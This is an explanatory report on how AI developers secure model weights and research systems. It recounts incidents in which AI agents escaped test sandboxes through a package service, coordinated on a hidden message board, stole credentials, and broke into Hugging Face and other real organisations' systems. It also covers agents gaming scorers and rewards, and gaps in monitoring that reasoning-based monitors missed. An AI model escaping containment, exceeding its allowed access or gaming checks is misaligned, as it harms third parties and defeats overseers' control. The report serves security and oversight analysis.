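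That count comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. The report gives two reasons for putting the weights first. The first is that they contain the result of all the expensive work of making a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

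The second reason is that weights are easier to guard than the alternatives. They fill a very large file, and most people who use a model never need to read all of it. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and many colleagues need to know it too. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the developer may not control it.

The second reason shows where protection is likely to work, not where the harm is. RAND acknowledged that source code, training data and architecture also matter, but left their protection to later work.

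### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to access the weights. They include exploiting out-of-date software, bribing an employee and, at the extreme, seizing the building by military force. RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation.

| Class | Rough resources | Examples |
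|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies |
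| 5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's help | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Each class of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. For example, a system at SL3 should withstand class 3 attackers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

The experts estimated how feasible each attack was for each class. They counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. Taking over a random company laptop with no useful permissions did not count. RAND was therefore rating systems partly by what an attacker could reach from them, but the only asset it considered was the weights.

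Every level includes measures for the systems around the weights. SL1 includes least privilege and a second proof of identity on sensitive accounts. At SL2, the security team reviews each new vendor and removes permissions that nobody needs. At SL3, RAND wants the developer to secure its whole supply chain, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners". SL4 allows only approved programs to run, especially in sandboxes, and SL5 restricts software and hardware to what the developer makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source.

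RAND's list of possible ways in is just as broad and includes printers, chat software, stores of compiled software, developers' sandboxes and the staging systems where engineers try out changes. RAND also cites the Target breach, but wrongly says the intruders used Target's heating and cooling system. They used a refrigeration contractor's credentials.

RAND's study covers all these systems because they might lead to the weights. It leaves out research on smaller models, tampering with a model, and misuse of a model through its ordinary interface. It therefore doesn't cover a test machine that runs a small model and has no route to the weights, even if that machine can reach somebody else's computers.

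### What a large file makes possible

RAND's recommendations for SL4 add hardware that limits how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and the hardware lets out 50 kilobytes a second, copying them would take 20 million seconds, or about 231 days. The same limit would still let the model send out roughly 8,000 words of answers every second, which is plenty for a research team. A thief would have to compete with that traffic for most of a year, and someone might notice the theft in that time.

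The limit is applied right beside the asset, so it works even if the intruder arrived by a route nobody knew about. However, it can't protect a copy of the weights stored elsewhere or stop an intruder from sending in a small change that alters the model. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The disagreement is easier to understand for a public service, because millions of users would need far more than 8,000 words a second.

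The same limit would barely delay the theft of an idea. At 50 kilobytes a second, a thief could send out a detailed written description of a new training method in a second or two.

### Knowledge that fits in a conversation

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applies the earlier method to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are worth stealing because they can greatly reduce the computing power a developer needs. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, improved algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. A thief with the necessary computers and staff could also use a stolen method to improve every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights would give them only one working model.

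The researchers identified 44 attack vectors with the help of 20 experts. All but six carry over from the study of weights. The new ones include drawing information out of an employee in conversation, exploiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts thought even the weakest class of attacker could carry out some of the 44, such as using exposed credentials or exploiting badly configured systems.

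Insights are harder to guard than weights, partly because they are in so many places. From SL2 upwards, a developer keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops, which rules out many attacks. It can't do the same with a training method, because the people developing it have to know it and use it in their code, documents and messages.

A valuable insight can also be small enough for a spy to pick up from an overheard phone call. The experts gave the example of the attention mechanism, the idea behind most modern language models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that organisations "might not be able to rely on protecting just a few crown jewels".

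They recommend compartmentalisation, which is segmentation applied to people and information as well as networks. Their five levels bring in more of the surrounding systems as they rise:

- Level 1 adds monitoring of important devices and private test copies of AI systems.
- Level 2 shares sensitive research only with teams that need it, and controls phones, browser extensions and the disposal of old hardware.
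- Level 3 creates formal compartments, divides the network, bans personal devices from AI research and gives outside code its own environment.
- Level 4 separates compartments with encryption, disconnects the production networks that handle the insights, and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside machines.
- Level 5 bars anyone from belonging to two of the top compartments, gives compartments separate suppliers and ends remote work on the protected insights.

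Compartments limit what any one stepping stone can lead to, but they also hinder research, which often depends on combining ideas from different teams. The experts mostly agreed that the higher levels would be costly, but disagreed about whether the insights were worth it.

The framework leaves that decision to the developer. A company can protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, or decide that a particular technique needs no special protection. The boundary again depends on the owner's judgment of what is valuable, and people may discuss an important technique for months before anyone recognises its importance.

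### One boundary inside another

The widest boundary so far is in a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of critical asset: the most capable models, the research and software that could help someone build similar ones, the data that goes into the models, and the models' outputs. An attacker could plant harmful material in the data or use the outputs to train an imitation. The standard also aims to keep attackers from altering these assets or making them unavailable, threats that RAND's studies mostly left aside.

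The design has an outer and an inner boundary. The outer one surrounds a network for training, research and internal use that has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network may link several offices and data centres, but any system with network access to the protected information must be in a physically secured area. As with the payment card rule, a system's connections bring it into scope regardless of what it stores.

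The weight enclaves are inside that network and contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights. They run only software that the developer has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code in them interactively. Each enclave must be in a single building, with hardware limiting how much data can leave. Larger transfers must be made on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

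Research systems are outside the enclaves but inside the disconnected network. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run their own experiments there, often with code that no person has fully reviewed. These experiments run in sandboxes with limited privileges. If a sandbox failed, the experiment could end up on the same network as valuable research and software, though not directly beside the weights or on the internet. The sandboxes therefore have to protect that research and software too.

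The standard treats suppliers and outside data as possible routes for attackers. Suppliers must pass security requirements on to their subcontractors, and all outside data stays in a physically separate area until it has passed automated screening. People review anything the screening flags. The screening is the weak point, since Thiergart and colleagues say that no available method works well enough against sophisticated attackers.

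Current AI chips can't stop someone from combining several permitted operations to leak data, much as the LastPass intruder combined what he had taken in two break-ins. The draft also describes a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, as a distinct kind of insider threat, but leaves measures specific to it to later versions. Many defences against state hackers should also help against such a model, but it would start inside the disconnected network with permission to run code, which state hackers usually don't.

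Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but it binds neither company.

### What the developers have committed to

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations by itself, because competitors with weaker protections might move ahead.

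Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined the security part of these mainly as protection against theft of the weights. This covered theft by criminal groups and most insiders, but not by sophisticated insiders, employees compromised by a state, or state hacking programmes that specifically target the company. For more dangerous models, Anthropic now recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's SL4, with the unusual exception that two developers bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights.

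Anthropic's current policy includes plans for research that cover much more than model weights. Once models can automate AI research or greatly speed it up, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of "all critical AI-development activities" and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It calls this "eyes on everything", though someone has to decide which activities are critical. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as public targets, not hard commitments.

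OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a broader set of critical assets ("model weights, training data, and customer data") and describes controls for network, device and personnel risks. Those risk categories show where an attack might come from, but not how strong an attacker OpenAI expects to stop. The most specific measures are for unreleased weights, which OpenAI protects with encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by more than one person.

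OpenAI published this framework in May 2026 to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes its older policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The older policy's controls for highly capable models include security reviews of important outside software. The newer framework's risk assessments apply to released models and, "in some cases", to models used internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI has since tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems.

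Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, presents security mainly as a way to prevent theft of model weights. It matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, from SL2 for several of them to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. RAND's SL2 already includes vendor reviews and limits on permissions, so the framework covers more than it seems to. It also inherits RAND's exclusions, since RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders, which it called one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

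All three companies have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code requires each developer to state which attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state, but the developer can decide how far to protect against states. The code's detailed measures mostly concern "unreleased model parameters", meaning weights the developer has not made public. They also include background checks for contractors who could get access to the weights, and sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out.

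| | Assets named | Attackers | Vendors | Research and test systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weights; critical development work | ASL-3 left out targeted state attacks and some insiders | Recommends central control of outside applications and updates | Plans to log all critical development |
| OpenAI | Weights, training data, customer data | Grouped as network, device and personnel risks | Reviews important outside software | Risk assessments cover some internal use |
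| Google DeepMind | Mainly weights | Depends on the RAND level; SL2 leaves out insiders | Covered through RAND's levels | Large models covered through RAND's levels |
| EU code | Mainly unreleased weights | Developer decides how far to go against states | Checks on contractors with possible access to weights | Sandboxes against models copying themselves out |

The documents differ more than they appear to in the table. Anthropic's entry on vendors is a recommendation that Anthropic also expects to meet, while OpenAI's is a control for models above a certain capability level. Google DeepMind describes its security as generally in line with RAND's levels, which leaves it room to decide which measures matter.

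The EU code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This is reasonable for theft, since a thief would gain little, but less so for stepping stones, because a weak model's test environment can hold the same credentials as a strong one's.

### The Mythos Preview case

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most closely restricted models. It offered the model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders in a private online forum had been using the model without permission.

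Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a third-party vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems.

The other details come from Bloomberg, which relied on a member of the group and evidence he provided. By that account, the group got in on the day of the announcement. One member already had some access through work for a contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model from what they knew of Anthropic's earlier ones. They reportedly used it regularly but avoided cybersecurity tasks because they wanted to try new models and not cause damage, though an outsider can't easily check their motives.

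The group could send requests to Mythos Preview and read its answers, but nobody reported that they had stolen its weights. Anthropic could still cut off their access, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights. The case therefore supports RAND's view that theft of weights is worse. It also shows that protecting the weights, for example with a strict limit on outgoing data, does little to stop an attacker who only wants to use the model.

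Anthropic's 2025 policy already addressed part of this problem by requiring the company to document how its models would meet the security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. It is unclear from the public accounts whether Anthropic's arrangements with this vendor fell short of that requirement or the vendor failed to follow them. Either way, the vendor's environment needed protection because of what people could reach from it, even if it contained little else.

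### Do developers protect only the weights?

The developers' own documents show that they protect more than the weights. OpenAI names training data and customer data alongside them, and Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work. Even RAND's study of weights lists measures for surrounding systems at every security level. Following the study in full would require a developer to review its vendors, keep its laptops up to date and consider its air conditioners.

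AI developers give model weights the most detailed and demanding protection, and they often protect other systems because attackers could reach the weights through them. This is a good way to set priorities for preventing weight theft, because developers can put their strongest barrier right beside the weights.

The approach is weaker against harms that don't involve moving the weights. The Mythos Preview group needed only a vendor's connection to the model. An agent in a test system could also cause harm by getting into another company's computers, without touching any weights. A developer tracing routes towards its weights could easily miss that route, because it leads away from them.

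## How a package service became a route out of OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment through a service that supplied software packages. The route led them away from the model weights, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Most public knowledge of what happened inside OpenAI comes from the technical report it published on 26 August.

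### The sandboxes and the package service

Each training or test run had its own sandbox, with tools such as a shell and a browser. OpenAI meant some sandboxes to have no internet access and gave others limited web access through a centrally controlled service. But agents often have to install software, and the packages they need normally come from public collections on the internet. OpenAI therefore ran a package service, a third-party product on its own machines. Sandboxes requested packages from this service, which fetched them from the public collections over the internet and kept copies.

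The package service was partly a security measure, because without it the sandboxes would have needed their own connections to the public package collections. When OpenAI (2026) first described the incident, on 21 July, it called the test environment "highly isolated" and said package installation was the only network use it allowed there. However, an access graph shows a path from the sandbox through the package service to the internet, so an agent that could misuse the service had indirect access to the internet.

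Many research workloads also logged in to the service with the same credential. OpenAI had designed it that way so that agents could get their packages, but as a result the service connected the sandboxes to each other as well as to the outside.

The test at the centre of the incident was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to find and exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous requests from customers. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a commercial product, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of what follows.

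### Two months of warnings

The problem began in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on the internet, which its sandbox could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, unsuccessfully, to reach the internet through the package service.

On 12 May another agent left a note on the service asking other agents to upload a database file it was missing. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and over time they wrote more of their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board. The agents wrote to it using the credential OpenAI had given them, so they did not need to exploit any flaw.

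By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload with web access found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, which happened more than six weeks later.

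On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

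OpenAI does not explain this advice. One possible reason is that the agents' task in ExploitGym is to break into software, so signs of a break-in may have looked like normal test activity.

The agents carried on for another week, until the volume of their activity made the service unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and opened a security incident. They took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, and reported the flaw to the vendor.

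The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders of the response did not know about the board, though an internal team had seen it in May and the on-call responders in June.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. An agent reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when the rebuilt service had been online for less than 47 hours.

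### From the package service to Hugging Face

Agents set up a new message board later on 8 July. On the night of 9 July, an agent took control of the machine its sandbox was running on and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection, but they did not cover the route through the package service, which the agent then used to reach the internet.

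Once outside, the agents moved through a series of systems that belonged to other people.

| July | System | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | An application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | A computer outside OpenAI to work from |
| 9 | A user's account at a storage service that OpenAI does not name | Somewhere to keep data and tools |
| 10 | A public dataset on Hugging Face | 14 users' credentials, which allowed uploads |
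| 11 | Hugging Face's data-processing workers | Production credentials, then the ability to run commands |
| 12 | Several Hugging Face clusters (groups of machines managed together) | Administrative access, private data and more credentials |
| 13 | Hugging Face's internal code store | Copies of four private repositories |

The Modal customer's application was running a test related to ExploitGym, and the agent that broke into it was looking for a task someone had already solved. It found nothing useful, but agents kept using the application as a base for later attacks.

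The workers are computers that process the datasets people upload to Hugging Face, so they have to handle files from strangers. They also held credentials for the company's production systems. Agents ran commands on 41 workers, and went from the first worker to administrative access on several clusters in less than 13 hours. The credentials they collected along the way gave them access to Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code store and staff messaging platform.

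OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They found that 1,200 agents had posted about 70,000 messages on the board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's records contain 17,613 actions over about four and a half days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach). The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

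### Inside OpenAI

The agents also continued to interfere with OpenAI's own systems. On 9 July they tampered with software that the package service stored for other tests, though OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the tampered software. On 13 July they regained administrator control of the service.

On 19 July, agents took over a machine that the package service ran on, moved into connected systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. In a separate run that day, a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself an administrator of the package service, without having to repeat the original break-in.

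A monitoring alert went off at 12:03 UTC that day, but responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and gained control of the cluster. An agent also solved the challenge it had been assigned, at 17:34.

On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for the message board. This gives some idea of how much the agents had managed to do since the rebuild.

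Several protections held. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the operation of its products. It found no effects at the unnamed storage service beyond the one user's account. Agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never became part of the company's software.

Modal's protections held too. Its technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes, and that Modal's platform and isolation were not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI agrees that the agents controlled the customer's container and not the platform beneath it. This is only modest evidence that Modal's isolation is strong, because the agents already had the internet-connected computer they needed and may not have tried very hard to get further.

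### The two companies' accounts

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion, on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI system but does not identify the model that powered it. The company had detected the intrusion by using AI to sift its security alerts. It reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but found no sign of tampering with public models, public datasets or its published software.

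The two accounts agree on the main sequence of events, and there is good evidence that they describe the same intrusion. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

Hugging Face says the intrusion started in its data-processing systems, while OpenAI traces the events back to training runs in May. Each company begins its account where the agents first got past its own defences. In both cases, this was a supporting system that had to deal with the outside world and was also connected to more sensitive systems.

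OpenAI's July and August accounts also differ in emphasis. In July, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The August report shows that the alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and concerned OpenAI's own systems. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Both accounts can be accurate, but the July one might lead readers to think that OpenAI had noticed its agents attacking Hugging Face.

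The explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face has also changed. OpenAI first said they were looking for solutions to the test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. In its August account, OpenAI also says that most of the agents already had the answer, but adds that its version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found it, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

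METR and Redwood examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, so they independently checked the attack but not the decisions OpenAI made in May and June. The public knows about those decisions only from OpenAI. That may change, because Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

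### Did OpenAI consider the service unimportant?

The view that the package service was treated as non-critical is inferred from how OpenAI shared, connected and monitored it. OpenAI has not said that anyone rated it that way. Ordinary training runs and hacking tests with the safeguards off used the same kind of service, often with the same credential. On 27 June, staff let a test continue even though they knew that agents were moving through the network from the service. They would probably have acted differently if they had regarded the service as part of the containment for OpenAI's riskiest tests.

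There is also evidence against this reading. OpenAI had introduced the service partly to limit contact with the internet, so somebody had considered its role in security. Staff also took it offline on the day they found the unauthorised administrator. OpenAI may have understood that the service was important to its research but lost track of what an agent in control of it could reach. That would be a mistake about how systems were connected, like most of the mistakes in the earlier breaches.

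The package service would have counted as important under existing rules, because it fits both NIST's rule for shared support systems and the payment card industry's category of "security-impacting" systems. RAND's list of possible routes to model weights also included stores of compiled software, but the route in this case led to the internet.

### Why it happened

People have blamed the way OpenAI drew the boundary, unknown flaws in the software, the models' training and the slow response. These explanations can all be true, since fixing any one of the problems might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

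There is a strong case that OpenAI drew the boundary too narrowly. Dubach writes that "an allowed dependency became an Internet path", and OpenAI itself concludes that blocking direct internet access was not enough when workloads could reach shared services. The refused connection on 9 July supports this, as does the message board, which at first worked entirely through access that OpenAI had granted. In OpenAI's defence, agents that can't install software can't do much useful work, so OpenAI had to supply packages somehow. Moving research to a disconnected network, as in the draft SL5 standard, would be a large change for most developers.

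OpenAI's July statements put more weight on a previously unknown flaw in the package service, but Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the vendor's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight such flaws. A company cannot repair a flaw that nobody knows about, which probably explains why the controls failed when they did.

The rest of the route depended less on unknown flaws. Hugging Face users had left credentials exposed, a Modal customer had left an application open to anyone, and the flaw that agents used against OpenAI's own machine on 19 July was already public. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the moves were familiar and only the speed and autonomy were new. After the early July repairs, the agents found a different flaw within two days. An operator that relies on a single service having no unknown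 flaws should expect this to happen again when its models are good at finding them.

The training explanation accounts for why the agents tried so hard to get out. The blogger thezvi stresses in *What Happened* that the message board first appeared during training, when the models did not have the excuse of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI found that agents in one of the research model's training runs increasingly probed systems outside their task, and that some received rewards after doing so. One agent was supposed to recreate a program, but it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.

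Difficult tasks seem to have made this worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because an agent that can solve its task has little reason to ask for help.

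By September, OpenAI was giving training more weight in explaining the intrusion. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that OpenAI first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue and later understood that models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. But training was not the only influence on the models' behaviour. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when a model had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. Training also can't explain why the attempts succeeded, which depended on what the package service could reach.

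The slow response is the best-documented explanation, because OpenAI gives the dates itself. Staff had three chances to connect the warnings: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The June alert came on a Saturday and the outage on Independence Day, so few people may have been on duty, although OpenAI does not say so.

Stopping the June run alone might not have achieved much, because agents in other runs had been using the board and reaching the internet for weeks. The better opportunity came between 5 and 7 July, when the evaluations were already suspended. If the leaders of the response had known what the internal team saw in May, they would have had good reason to keep the evaluations suspended until they understood how agents were reaching the internet. Instead, they repaired the flaw that had given agents administrator control and restarted the tests.

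OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It has since deployed monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

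## Which AI workloads were monitored and contained

OpenAI had been monitoring its models' written reasoning well before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, this monitoring had focused on employees' use of the models for coding, not on research workloads such as training runs and tests. The agents that broke in were in research workloads, so the monitoring that might have caught them was mostly applied to other work.

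Four choices together set the scope of a control measure:

- Which models does it cover? It might include only models on sale, or experimental versions too.
- Which environments does it cover? Coding, training and testing usually happen in different ones.
- Which actions does it check or block?
- Whose systems does it take into account? A developer might consider only its own machines, or also those of its partners and of strangers its models could harm.

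Suppose the accountant has a program that checks his paperwork agent. It might cover the version he uses every day but not the new one he is testing, and the office server but not the laptop where he runs trials. It might review the emails the agent sends but not the files it reads, and raise an alarm if the agent damages the office's records but not if it submits a false form on a client's website.

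The program misses an action if any one of these choices excludes it. If each choice left out a tenth of the agent's activity and the four gaps were unrelated, the program would check 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of what the agent did. In practice the gaps probably overlap, because people try out new versions in test environments. The overlap raises the percentage checked, but it also means that the least familiar models get the least supervision.

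### OpenAI's research workloads

OpenAI's research environment had some monitoring. The cybersecurity tool that raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July could detect machines probing the network or unusual account use. It could not show what an agent was trying to do, which the agent's written reasoning might have revealed.

OpenAI also had a suitable check that it did not use in these tests. Users of Codex, its coding agent, can turn on an automatic reviewer, a second model that examines actions needing extra permissions before they happen. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. OpenAI had switched off its product filters so that they would not lower the test scores, but a monitor that only raises alarms should not affect the scores.

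OpenAI has since extended monitoring of reasoning and tool use to training runs and tests of its frontier models. It aims to cover every workload in which a model is connected to tools, and was still working towards that in late August.

OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, but it counts from when a monitor surfaces the activity, which excludes any delay in noticing it. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. That rule would probably have stopped the ExploitGym run of 27 June, because responders had already confirmed that agents were moving through the network. It would also have helped on 19 July, when responders took hours to begin stopping the runs.

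OpenAI already knew which behaviour mattered when it estimated that this monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face breach. It says hindsight made such behaviour easier to recognise in its reviews of old transcripts, and hindsight probably helped with the estimate too. The estimate also doesn't include how many false alarms staff would have had to handle in the same week. An alert a day before the breach might have come after the agents had escaped, since they reached the internet about three days before they got into Hugging Face's production systems.

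Covering every model also requires knowing which ones are running. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all workloads that used the research model's family. They then found another version from the same family still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

### A partner's test environment

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems.

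All three involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that builds such tests and helps run them. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The environment did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
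- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public collection, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

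An inventory that ranked systems by value would have put this environment near the bottom, because it had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data and its contents were fictional. Anthropic says that such an environment "may appear to be low-risk", but that capable agents can be a substantial threat even with no sensitive information nearby. The environment could reach the whole internet, and the organisations harmed were ones that Anthropic would have had no reason to list among its assets.

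Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April. Staff set the computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, retired some shared services, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. The company was also monitoring its internal coding agents. It admits that this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for the rest it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

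Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic does not give the size of its samples, but if it had reviewed a random tenth of the 141,006 runs, it would have had a 47 per cent chance of picking at least one of the six harmful runs (1 − 0.9⁶) and a 10 per cent chance of picking the run with the malicious package.

### The incident that the first review missed

Anthropic limited the July review to runs that it believed could have reached the internet, although the incidents had happened because nobody knew which runs could. It relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs that also turned out to have internet access. In September, Anthropic reported that staff had found this set in August while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early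 version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test from the same partner.

In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar complains that the earliest incident disclosed to the office, from April, went undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven. The office also argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic's account largely supports this criticism, since its review began only after OpenAI's announcement. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed anything either.

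Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models had not made other attacks of this kind on outsiders. It is weaker evidence about harm inside Anthropic's own network, because an agent might do such harm without leaving a web address in its transcript.

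Anthropic now runs a program in its internal cybersecurity tests that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the program finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has put a similar program into higher-risk training environments, and it reviews transcripts from most other internal work by its frontier agents. It has also asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor them in real time.

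Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the incidents, again with hindsight. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's estimate, although OpenAI's monitors examine actions as well as reasoning. A developer could monitor every workload and still miss a case like this one if the monitor relied too much on the model's explanation.

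### Actions on ordinary websites

Sometimes a model is supposed to have internet access, and control then depends on which actions the measures cover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one such case, the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved the websites of US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and the behaviour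 much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

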